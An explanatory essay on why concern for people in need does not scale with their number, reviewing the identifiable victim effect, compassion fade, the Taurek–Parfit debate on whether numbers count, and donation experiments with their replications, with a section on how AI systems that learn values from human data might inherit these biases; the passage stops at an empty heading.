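# Why empathy does not grow with the number of people in need, and what follows for AI systems that learn values

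## What belief-triggered empathy is

Belief-triggered empathy is concern for others that comes from believing or imagining something about them, without needing to see or hear them. Someone who reads a charity's letter and sends money to a country they have never visited is acting on it. The strength of this concern often has little to do with how many people are in need. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) tested two appeals at an American university, both drawn from Save the Children's website. One described Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and included her picture. The other gave figures, including food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia in immediate need of food. People often give more for the one child, as they did in this study, although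 FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry in an online atlas of replications lists a 2024 repeat that found no such difference.

The pattern also matters for artificial intelligence, because several ways of getting a machine to act for people's good are based on human feelings, choices or writing, and a fault in these may carry over to the machine.

### Feeling, understanding and concern

The word "empathy" covers at least three things, which Zaki and Ochsner (2016) separate in *Empathy*: experience sharing (feeling some of what another person feels), mentalizing (working out what another person feels or thinks), and prosocial motivation (the drive to help). Experience sharing appears earliest. In their first week, babies become distressed when they hear another baby crying, but not when they hear a recording of their own cries. Mentalizing appears around the first birthday at the earliest,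 and it takes time and attention even in adults. Either ability can be impaired without the other. People with psychopathy can often tell what someone else feels without sharing any of it. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think, yet show ordinary distress when others suffer.

Concern for another's welfare is different again, and Loewenstein and Small call it sympathy in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* (2007). They point out that understanding another person's feelings is neither necessary nor sufficient for sympathy. Someone who delivers a wounding insult has to know exactly what will hurt, but need not care about the other person's welfare. And a parent can worry about a feverish child who is playing happily, even though the child feels no distress for the parent to share.

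"Belief-triggered empathy" here means concern, because concern moves people to give. The distinction between concern and shared feeling matters when many people are in need. Anyone can understand that three million children are hungry, but nobody can share the hunger of three million, because no one has an experience of that size to share. Concern could in principle grow with the number of people if it follows from understanding, but it is hard to see how it would if it follows from shared feeling.

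### Caring about people one has never met

Loewenstein and Small suppose that sympathy evolved for the care of offspring and later spread to unrelated people. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson takes a similar view in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), where he describes human parental care as flexible enough to extend well past one's own children, even to pets. If so, people should feel more tenderness toward strangers who more closely resemble their own children. To test this, Batson and three colleagues gave undergraduate women a newspaper article to read, so nobody in need had to be in the room.

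In such cases, a belief triggers the empathy. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's social drives with AI safety in mind, argues in *Social drives 1* that people can get a reward merely by thinking. For example, someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, though nothing around them has changed. Byrnes uses the term Sympathy Reward for the reward a person gets from thinking that a friend feels good and the penalty from thinking that the friend feels bad. This too can happen when the friend is out of sight.

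People can feel concern for suffering they believe is happening but cannot see, however far away it is, and famine relief depends on this. But a belief about distant people has to take some form in the mind, such as a face, a figure or a half-remembered headline, and how much a person feels depends on the form. Loewenstein and Small list what strengthens sympathy: nearness, similarity to oneself, novelty, vivid images, and being in the same state as the victim. None of these makes anyone more deserving of help. A clear enough picture can produce the feeling even without the belief. Readers of *Charlotte's Web* can cry over the death of a spider they know is fictional, even on a fourth reading. A true belief with no picture attached, however, may produce almost no feeling.

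Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments give a rough idea of how much nearness matters. Milgram's subjects thought they were giving another person electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. When the victim was out of sight in another room and only pounded on the wall, 34% of subjects defied the experimenter, compared with 70% when they had to hold the victim's arm on the shock plate. Subjects believed much the same thing about the shocks in both cases. Loewenstein and Small, who describe the experiment, acknowledge that feelings of responsibility or fear of reprisals might explain some of the difference.

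Attention matters too, and much smaller cues can shift it. *Salience* is how strongly something draws attention, whatever its importance. Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, asked people in Britain to divide £10 between the British Red Cross and the International Red Cross. They first told some participants to expect a survey about homelessness and others to expect one about victims of war. The people expecting questions about war gave 12% more to the international charity. The announcement changed whom the donors had in mind without telling them anything about either charity.

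Feeling and calculation are not necessarily opposed, although Loewenstein and Small come close to treating them that way when they describe sympathy as caring but irrational and deliberation as rational but uncaring. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* reports that among effective altruists, people who try to give where money does the most good, those with more empathic ability also favoured fair and effective helping more strongly. This is a correlation, and it does not show whether anyone's feeling increases with the number of people in need.

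### Individual and statistical lives

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction behind most of this research, between an individual life and *statistical lives*, in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the passage. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, Schelling expects small donations to swamp the post office. If the hospitals of Massachusetts deteriorate without a sales tax and preventable deaths rise by a barely perceptible amount, he expects few people to cry or donate. Those extra deaths are statistical lives because real people will die, but nobody can say beforehand which ones.

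Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, explains the idea with a city of one million people, where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The expected number of lives saved is

1,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 2.

For any one resident the risk falls by 0.0002 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Economists ask what residents would pay for the reduction and divide the answer by the size of the reduction. If the average resident would pay 10 dollars (an invented figure), the value of a statistical life is 10 ÷ (1/500,000), or 5 million dollars. Schelling hoped this method would spare economists from having to price life itself. Psychologists used the distinction to ask why the girl gets the money if a death is equally bad whoever dies.

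The passage cannot settle that, because the girl differs from the hospital patients in several ways at once. Jenni and Loewenstein count four:

- People know vivid details about her.
- Her death is certain unless someone acts, whereas statistical deaths are matters of probability.
- She is the whole of her own reference group, so saving her saves one out of one.
- The decision comes after her misfortune has struck, while decisions about public safety usually come before.

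All four factors favoured Jessica McClure, the toddler who was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein's two studies suggested that the proportion saved mattered most.

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested whether identification has an effect by itself. Players who had kept 10 dollars could share it with an anonymous player who had lost theirs. Some drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. The number revealed nothing about the recipient, yet players gave more when they drew it first and so already had a particular person to give to.

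### What each effect compares

Identification, the number of victims and vividness are therefore different variables, and a charity can change any one of them without changing the others. It can name eight children, mention one child without giving a name, or describe a crowded camp in painful detail without singling anyone out. Researchers have named several comparisons, but writers do not always distinguish between them.

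The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to help a specific, described person more than unidentified or statistical victims with the same need. The players with their drawn numbers suggest that even the description is unnecessary. The *singularity effect* is, broadly, the tendency to give more to a single victim than to a group with the same need. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported a narrower version, in which identification raises giving for one victim but not for a group. Two other terms describe how responses change as the number in need grows. *Compassion fade* is a fall in feeling or helping as the number of victims rises, as when a donor would give $10 for one child but $6 for a thousand. *Scope insensitivity* is a response that changes little when the number of people, animals or things affected changes a great deal, as when a donor would give $10 for one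 child and $11 for a thousand. It is a milder failing than compassion fade, and may not be a failing at all.

*Psychophysical numbing* is the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk in total. Small (2010) likens it to patterns in perception. Ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm people more than ten deaths in a country of many millions. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* lists the weight people give to proportions separately from their response to a single identified victim.

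People's judgments also depend on whether they see one option alone (*separate evaluation*) or compare two or more side by side (*joint evaluation*). When Small and colleagues compared Rokia's appeal with the famine figures, each donor in the comparison saw only one of the two, so none of them chose one girl over millions. The inconsistency is between two groups of donors, and an individual donor who saw both might well reject it.

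### Three ways an AI could come to care about people

We say here that an AI system cares about people if their welfare affects what it does, whether or not it feels anything.

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number, the *reward*, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number, which for a cleaning robot might be one point per gram of dust collected. In symbols, r = R(s), where r is the reward and s is the state of the room as the robot's sensors record it.

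An agent receives a *belief-triggered reward* when it believes or imagines something, here that another being is happy or suffering, and not only when it perceives it. The rule becomes r = R(b), where b is the agent's picture of the world, including places its sensors do not reach. Byrnes notes that most research on reinforcement learning (training by reward) has nothing like this, though it is ordinary in human brains. A household robot built this way could receive a reward for concluding that its owner, away at work, is well. The definition does not require r to grow with the number of people in b. The rule could add up everyone's welfare, or it could respond to whichever person b depicts most clearly.

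Designers could write such a reward themselves, but anything they left out would count for nothing. Banzhaf describes a similar problem at RAND, a think tank working for the US Air Force. In a study completed in 1950, its analysts used a computer to compare more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for a strike on the Soviet Union, looking for the most damage within a fixed budget. They gave the lives of the aircrews zero weight, partly because they saw no way to quantify them. They recommended attacking with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force, many of whose leaders were former pilots, was furious.

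The alternative to writing the goal down is *value learning*, which means any method by which an AI system acquires its goals from data about people, such as their choices, ratings or writing. In one form, a program takes a record of what people chose and searches for a reward function under which those choices would make sense. Suppose the record consists of gifts made in response to the two Save the Children appeals, with more money for Rokia. The donors may value one girl above several million people, or they may value everyone alike and something distorted their giving. The record fits both explanations, so the program needs a further assumption about how people make mistakes.

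Language models acquire any values they have through training on human text and ratings. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. People then rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they like more probable. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*. It can show concern for people without anyone writing a rule about it. That concern can come from the raters' preferences and from the novels, news stories and charity appeals in the training text, most of which evoke sympathy by focusing on one person. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) looks for the identifiable victim effect in instruction-tuned models.

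People might neglect numbers because feeling depends on pictures, because they turn away from distress too large to bear, because their gift seems too small to matter, or because they judge by proportions. These causes may not all be present in an AI system, whether its values come from a reward written by designers, from inferences about human choices, or from training on human text and ratings. For example, a program has no need to turn away from a painful thought unless its reward penalizes that thought. But a system trained on human choices or writing could neglect numbers just because the people who supplied the data did, even if none of the human causes operate in the system itself.

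## Whether it is wrong to care less per person as numbers grow

To call a pattern of giving biased, we need a standard for unbiased giving, and that standard depends on which number the donor is responding to. We need to distinguish giving the same amount however many people are in need, giving less as more people are in need, and giving the same amount however many people the choice would save.

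### What five dollars buys

Suppose $5 feeds one child for a day, and a donor reads an appeal describing either one hungry girl or three million hungry children. A gift of any given size buys the same amount of food in both cases. A donor who would give $5 either way is therefore making no error, even though the donation does not grow with the number of children in need.

The size of the need can still matter in one way. Once someone has paid for the girl's food, further gifts to her do little good, whereas three million children can use every gift. This is a reason to give the larger group at least as much.

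If a donor gives $5 for the girl but only $3 for the millions, the drop therefore needs another explanation. The donor may believe that large relief operations waste money, that governments will step in, or that help spread so thinly does nobody any good. If the belief is true, the smaller gift may be sensible, and the number of children mattered only as evidence for that belief. A donor who has no such belief and still gives less is buying less food at the same price for no reason.

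Suppose two rescue operations cost the same, but one would save one child and the other would save eight. A donor who does not mind which goes ahead is not responding to the number of children saved. This is the clearest failure of the three, because the choice determines how many children live. It is also a better test of concern than the size of a gift, because someone who would give everything they own to save one child could not give more to save eight, even if they cared more about saving the eight.

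If the one child is among the eight, the larger operation saves seven more children without loss to anyone, and indifference is very hard to defend. If the eight are all different children, choosing them means leaving the one to die, and some philosophers deny that saving more people is enough to make that the right choice.

### Taurek's coin and Parfit's reply

The usual argument for saving the eight is that each life adds the same value, so eight lives add eight times as much as one. People already add up harms and benefits within their own lives. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from an online guide to utilitarianism, gives the example of visiting the dentist, where a person accepts some unpleasantness now to avoid worse later. Utilitarians also add up harms and benefits across different people. This step is open to challenge, because the dentist's patient both bears the unpleasantness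 and benefits from the visit, while a child left behind gains nothing from the rescue of eight others.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that we should save one group over another just because there are more people in it. He imagines owning a supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of living, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

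Taurek first notes that many people think the owner may give the drug to David if David is a friend. But preferring David could hardly cancel a real duty to save the five. If the five had a contract for the drug, the owner would still owe it to them, whatever he felt about David. Taurek concludes that the owner never had a duty to save the five. He then supposes that the drug belongs to David. Few would say that David must die so that five strangers can live, and if someone told him that five deaths were worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" If David may put himself first, Taurek sees no reason why another owner may not side with him.

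Taurek's argument rests on a claim about loss. Each of the five would lose a life, and so would David, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because he values objects for their worth to him. He cares about people because of what they themselves stand to lose, which he grasps by empathising with each of them. Nobody can share the hunger of three million children, but on Taurek's view this is not a defect in their empathy.

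Taurek accepts that numbers can matter in one kind of case. A Coast Guard captain must choose between rescuing a crowd at one end of a volcanic island and a handful of people at the other. The captain may have a duty to head for the crowd, because the ship belongs to all the islanders, and they could have agreed, before knowing where they would be standing, on a rule that gave each of them the best chance of rescue. This argument gives charities little support for putting larger groups first. When the islanders lend their ship to rescue people on a poorer island, who own no share in it, Taurek doubts that sailing first to the crowd shows equal concern for everyone there.

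Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rebuts Taurek's arguments one by one. David may keep his drug because the life at stake is his own, and that permission does not extend to bystanders. If it did, someone who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, at no personal sacrifice, would be free to save the arm, because the arm's owner would be free to do so. Taurek accepts this result, but few others will. Friendship may release a person from a duty when a mere preference could not, because losing someone we love is a heavy loss.

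Parfit argues that suffering can be added up, starting with suffering within a single life. A person who endures fifty headaches suffers more than a person who endures one, and might reasonably prefer a single migraine to the fifty, even though they are never all felt at once. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering in total. Many people would still spare one person agony rather than spare a crowd minor pains, and Parfit suggests they may be giving priority to whoever would be worst off. That priority doesn't favor David, who stands to lose exactly what each of the five stands to lose. Parfit concludes that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

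The headache example shows that a sum of suffering can make sense even if nobody feels it, but not that sums across people matter morally. A follower of Taurek can still deny that they do, but must then accept tossing a coin to decide between saving one life and saving fifty. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes an intermediate position, that numbers count but a coin toss may still be right when the groups are almost equal, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001. This exception would not cover a choice between one person and eight.

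Charity raises a further difficulty, because many people regard giving as optional. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, is puzzled by a case in which he could save either one stranger or five others, and either rescue would require a heroic sacrifice. If he may refuse to do either, it seems odd that saving the one could be wrong. Yet a rescuer who has decided to make the sacrifice could save five people instead of one. Similarly, a donor's freedom to keep $5 does not make every use of it equally good.

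### Identified and statistical lives

Unlike the children in the famine figures, the girl in the appeal is identified, and several philosophers think this can matter morally even when the numbers are equal. The preference for identified people affects public spending as well as private gifts. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, a volume edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), links this preference to a habit of putting treatment before prevention.

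Much of the debate takes place within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists weigh each person's objection separately, so many small complaints cannot add up to a large one. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, tests the main arguments on a rescue case. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of four other women, though nobody knows which. A rescuer can save Alice or the other woman who would die, but not both.

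Johann Frick's version of contractualism favours Alice. He measures each person's claim by her prospects before anyone acts. Alice has the strongest claim because she faces certain death, while each of the others faces a one-in-four risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the reasoning with Frick's example of a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, so a doctor with one patient would choose it. Frick holds that a doctor with a million patients should choose it too, although about 1,000 will die. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, similarly defends doing what is best in expectation for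 everybody. But if the doctor knew in advance which 1,000 children a vaccine would fail, Frick would choose the vaccine that saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.

Rüger objects that the verdict then depends on what the chooser knows. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, who will either kill one hostage, Zeta, or slightly injure the other 25. If the chooser can see Zeta in the fatal box, Frick's rule protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies, and the rule lets the villain kill. Rüger cannot see how opaque glass could make that difference. Tomi Francis also finds it implausible to give identified people priority, as such views do.

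Other ways of weighing complaints give Alice no advantage. Scanlon's original theory compares how people fare once the outcome is known, here one death against one death. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, would discount a complaint by the chance that someone, whoever that is, suffers the harm. Someone is certain to die on either side, so the complaints are equal.

*Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels, 2012) discusses the same preference. Żuradzki draws from it the argument that fairness gives Alice a stronger claim to help, because the risk is concentrated on her but spread over the others. This argument treats a chance of survival as a good in itself. Caspar Hare objects that a person who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of living.

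Hare has a different reason for saving Alice, which applies only if no fact settles which of the four would have died. In that case, helping the four raises each one's chance of survival from 75% to 100%, which is quite good for each of them, while helping Alice is very good for her. Hare thinks we should favor the more concentrated benefit, other things being equal. If a hidden gene determines who would have died, the argument no longer applies, even though the rescuer knows no more than before. Żuradzki reasonably calls this difference arbitrary.

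In the newest defence, *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025), Zameska compares firing a revolver at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, to destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. This argument does not favour Alice, because the woman who would die among the other four certainly exists, as do the hungry children in famine statistics.

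None of these arguments has much force once the numbers differ. Suppose two of the four will die without help, and the rescuer can save either Alice or those two. Hare would save the two. Frick's rule alone would still favor Alice, because she faces certain death while each of the four faces a one-in-two risk. But Frick treats the rule as one consideration among several, which a large enough number of lives can outweigh.

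A famine also differs from Alice's case because the children in the statistics may be just as hungry as the girl in the photograph. Żuradzki describes a variant in which all five people will die without help, and the rescuer can save either one known person or a random one of the other four. If chances are goods to share fairly, the rescuer should give the four a quarter-chance each, so Daniels's argument now favours the unidentified people. Frick's rule would still favour the known person, whose rescue would be certain. But that rule gives no weight to the photograph itself, and Żuradzki denies that knowing someone's name or number creates any moral reason to prefer them.

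### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom agrees with Taurek that empathy does not add up across people, but he considers this a flaw. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he uses "empathy" to mean feeling what you believe another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight, which lights up a small area and leaves the rest dark. People tend to empathize with those who are near, attractive or similar to themselves. For example, if a vaccine made a particular girl seriously ill, sympathy for her could lead people to stop the vaccinations, even though more children would then die. Nobody can feel for those children because nobody knows who they would be. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare without mirroring their feelings, and deciding how to help by weighing benefits and drawbacks.

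This is a good argument against letting shared feeling decide how much help to send, but a weaker one for relying on compassion instead. Loewenstein and Small point out that concern for others also grows with nearness, similarity and vivid images. Rational compassion has to rely on reasoning to take account of how many people need help, and reasoning could correct empathy as well.

Jamil Zaki and other psychologists reply that people can choose to seek out empathy or avoid it, so it is not a reflex. A donor who feels nothing about a famine can, for example, read about one family caught up in it. Choosing empathy in this way can make up for distance or dislike, but it will not make anyone care a thousand times as much about a thousand families. The donor also has to know already that the famine deserves attention.

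Another reply is that concern without feeling may not move anyone to act. David Hume thought that reason alone never could. As Żuradzki notes, Small and colleagues found that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect reduced total giving, which suggests that weakening the feeling for one child does not automatically produce concern for the rest. Bloom can answer that compassion is also a feeling and can motivate people to act. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both can accept that people need some feeling to make them give and something other than feeling to take account of how many need help.

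### Three ways to count

Anyone who counts the people saved needs a rule for how value grows with their number. If n is the number saved and V(n) is the value of saving them, the simplest rule is linear, V(n) = n. A logarithmic rule, such as V(n) = log₂(n + 1), rises without limit but more and more slowly. A bounded rule, such as V(n) = 1,000n ÷ (n + 999), approaches a ceiling, here 1,000, but never reaches it. All three formulas give one person a value of 1.

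| Rule | 1 person | 100 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| Bounded | 1 | 91.0 | 999.0 |

Under the logarithmic and bounded rules, value per person falls as the number of people grows, so caring less per person is not always inconsistent. But indifference between saving one child and saving eight is not justified under any of the rules, because eight are worth 8 under the linear rule, 3.2 under the logarithmic rule and 7.9 under the bounded rule. A larger rescue is also never worth less than a smaller one, because none of the curves turns downward.

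Linear value treats every person alike, wherever they come in the count. Its cost appears when someone multiplies value by probability. Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and promises to save 10²⁰ people with it, and the donor puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. The expected number saved is

10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁸,

or 100 million people, so the donor should pay the stranger rather than save a million people for certain. Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging. A defender of linear value can say that bigger promises deserve less belief. That only works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised number rises, and nothing guarantees that it will.

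Taking logarithms makes the mugging much harder but not impossible. To outweigh saving one person for certain, the stranger would have to promise a number with about 300 billion digits, and such numbers exist. The rule also gives strange results for ordinary risks. Under it, saving 100 people for certain is worth 6.66, while a one-in-three chance of saving a million is worth only 6.64, although the gamble saves more than 333,000 people on average.

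The bounded rule stops the mugger completely, since a one-in-a-trillion chance can never be worth more than a billionth of a point. But under this rule, saving one million people is worth 999.0 points and saving ten million is worth 999.9, so saving the extra nine million adds less than saving the first person. A higher ceiling would have the same problem at larger numbers.

To apply either curved rule, we also have to decide whom to count in n. If n covers only the people saved by one operation, splitting the operation in two can raise the total value without saving anyone else. On the logarithmic rule, one rescue of a million people is worth 19.9, while two rescues of half a million each are worth 37.9 in total. If n covers everyone whom anyone has ever saved, the value of rescuing a child today depends on how many strangers other people rescued long ago.

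## Donation experiments and their replications

Psychologists usually study these effects by paying people a few dollars for an unrelated survey, handing them a charity's appeal, and counting how much they donate in an envelope. Each person normally sees only one version of the appeal. Several experiments published between 1997 and 2014 found large differences in donations between versions. Later studies with far more participants have mostly found small differences or none.

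### A recipient chosen in advance

The experiment with the drawn numbers is the purest test of identification, because the players learned nothing about the person they could help. Small and Loewenstein ran it with 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Players who had already drawn a recipient's number gave $3.42 of their $10 on average, while players who had yet to draw gave $2.12. Nearly the same share gave nothing (15% and 19%), so the early draw mostly changed how much people gave, not whether they gave. But the experimenters assigned people to the two versions in whole groups of ten, so a mood or habit shared within a group could be mistaken for an effect of the timing.

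Their second experiment took place at an airport, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh. After earning $5 for a survey, 234 people read a letter asking for money for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes with needy families. The letter described four families on the waiting list, including a single father who worked as a painter. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, but the letter didn't identify it. In the other, the charity would choose later. People gave an average of $2.93 if the family had been chosen and $2.33 if it had not. The percentages who gave anything were 70% and 57%, respectively.

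To compare results across currencies, psychologists use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. It is about 0.6 for the students and 0.26 for the Pittsburgh donors. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the more generous group gives the larger amount about 66% of the time when d is 0.6, 57% when it is 0.26, and 53% when it is 0.1.

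### Rokia, the famine figures and a lesson about bias

Real appeals do describe people, and Small and colleagues wanted to know whether donors who learn about the identifiable victim effect would correct it. In Study 1 they approached 121 people who were sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each of them $5 for a survey. Everyone then received either Rokia's appeal or the famine figures. Half of them first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. The average gifts were:

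| | Rokia | Famine figures |
|---|---:|---:|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson almost closed the gap, but only because people gave Rokia less than half as much. Gifts in response to the famine figures rose by nine cents, which could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both appeals, giving fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

Readers may have taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and given less to please the researchers. Study 2 tested this with 99 people, who all read a lesson. For half of them, the lesson described the same bias as a weaker reaction to statistics instead. All four groups gave between $1.00 and $1.43 on average, and the wording made no significant difference.

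In Study 3, the researchers combined the two kinds of appeal without mentioning any bias. Among 159 people, those who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read only the figures gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, 40% less than those who read only about Rokia. A follow-up experiment by Kogut and Ritov, which Small and colleagues describe, found something similar when donors could give to one child, to a group, or to both. The preference for the single child disappeared, and donations fell.

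The figures may have made a gift to Rokia seem too small to matter, or they may have led people to calculate rather than feel. Study 4 was meant to test the second explanation separately, using exercises unrelated to famine. Some of the 165 participants did sums, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". People then gave Rokia $1.19 on average if they had done sums and $2.34 if they had described feelings, while people shown the famine figures instead gave about $1.50 after either exercise. Every participant did one of the exercises, so the study alone can't show whether the sums lowered gifts or describing feelings raised them. The sums seem the more likely cause, because people who had done neither exercise gave Rokia $2.83 in Study 1 and $2.38 in Study 3.

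Small and colleagues conclude that deliberation removes sympathy for a single victim without creating any for large groups of victims. But they don't think deliberation always makes people less generous, and they cite an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants decided whether people with AIDS should receive subsidised drugs. Liberal participants were less willing to subsidise patients they blamed for their own infection, but only when a second task distracted them. When they had time to think, they treated these patients the same as others.

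In these experiments, Rokia's appeal gave her name and photograph, and it described one child instead of millions. Any of these features could have raised donations, so another design was needed to separate the effect of the number of victims from the effect of identifying them.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Participants read about either one or eight sick children whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. The children were either unidentified or identified by age, name and photograph, which made four groups in a two-by-two design. The eight photographs of single children came from the group portrait, so the same faces appeared in the single-child and group conditions.

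In every version, donors had to raise 1,500,000 shekels, about $300,000, or nobody would get the drug. The same sum would therefore save either one child or eight, unlike the $5 for meals, so donors had a reason to give more to the group.

Study 2 asked 112 students how much they would give. Identifying a single child raised the average from 36.1 to 52.9 shekels, but identifying eight children lowered it from 45.4 to 29.9. The *interaction* is the difference between these two changes:

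(52.9 − 36.1) − (29.9 − 45.4) = 16.8 + 15.5 = 32.3 shekels.

If identification had the same effect for one child as for eight, an interaction at least this strong would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. The drop for the eight children was not significant by itself. Kogut and Ritov conclude that identification increases donations for a single victim but has little effect on donations for a group, which is the narrow form of the singularity effect.

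They had already varied the amount of detail in Study 1, with 247 students. A single child drew an average of 47 shekels if unidentified, 26 if students knew only the child's age, 73 with a name added, and 84 with a photograph as well. For eight children, the average stayed between 43 and 47 whatever the students knew. Only the photograph made a clear difference for the single child. The lower average for a child of known age is probably noise, because each group had only about 31 students and the spread within most groups was at least as large as the average.

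In Study 3, 78 students each received ten shekels and could donate any part of it, or add more of their own, to an Israeli charity for children with cancer. Donations averaged 6.37 shekels for the single child and 3.22 for the group, a d of about 0.7. This supports a preference for one child over eight, but all the children were identified, so the study could not test the interaction again.

### From one child to two

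Eight children may receive less in donations than one, and Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) suspected in *Compassion Fade* that the decline starts with the second child. They gave Swedish students Rokia's appeal, a matching one for a nine-year-old boy named Moussa, or one for both children. In Study 1a, 208 students said how much they would donate, up to 70 kronor. Those shown one child offered an average of 37.7 kronor, and those shown both offered 26.3.

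Study 1b repeated the comparison with 168 students and 70 kronor that they had just earned. The averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor. The difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In Study 2, each of 107 students made decisions about one, two and eight children, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one of them. Average gifts fell from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor. The decline was statistically clear but small, about 14% from one child to eight.

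Study 3 tested a remedy. It showed 131 students either one child or a group of two or eight, described as unrelated children or as a family. Unrelated children appeared in separate photographs, and families appeared together in one.

| Children | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

When the children were described as a family, average offers, in kronor, returned to the level for a single child. Västfjäll and colleagues had set out to extend an earlier experiment by Smith, Faro and Burson, which found much larger gifts for six siblings than for the same six children described as unrelated. Eight siblings drew no more than one child, so donors no longer gave less as the number of children grew, but they didn't give more either. The groups were small, with about 26 students in each.

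In Study 4, 559 students in Oregon chose between two plans for handling a toxic chemical leak. One plan carried equal chances of 60 or 40 deaths, an average of 50. The other carried equal chances of 150 deaths or none, an average of 75. About half chose the second plan. When its better outcome included the death of one named and pictured engineer, only 34% chose it, although the average number of deaths rose by just 0.5. The share was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three.

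Västfjäll and colleagues interpret this as the singularity effect applied to losses. But many students said they liked the chance that nobody would die, and the first engineer's death removed that chance, which could also explain the result. No version of the study had one unnamed death, so it cannot separate the effect of identifying the victim from the students' preference for a chance of no deaths.

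### The same rescue from a larger camp

The experiments described so far changed how many people a gift could help. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the value of human life*, instead held the number saved constant and changed how many were in danger. For example, aid might save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 people, or 41% of the camp, or the same number in a camp of 250,000, or 1.8%. Participants in two studies showed psychophysical numbing, judging such a rescue more beneficial when fewer people were at risk.

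Preferring the smaller camp doesn't lead to more deaths if the two rescues really are equal, but it does when people accept a smaller rescue because it covers a larger share of those in danger. Fetherstonhaugh's third study came closer to testing this second case. Participants said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding, and they set the minimum much higher when the disease threatened more lives.

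Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured the effects by *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation in answers that one factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside. The effect in Study 2 was .55 originally and .62 and .24 in the two repeats, all in the same direction. In the original Study 1 and both repeats, the effect was in the opposite direction, with people preferring to save the same number from the larger population. That effect was .14 originally and .06 to .21 in the repeats.

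Three reversals of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including how people compare the options and whether they favour their own country. Whatever the reason, people do not seem to follow a fixed rule that lives count for less in a larger disaster. A very strong preference for high proportions can reverse when the form of the question changes.

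### What larger samples found

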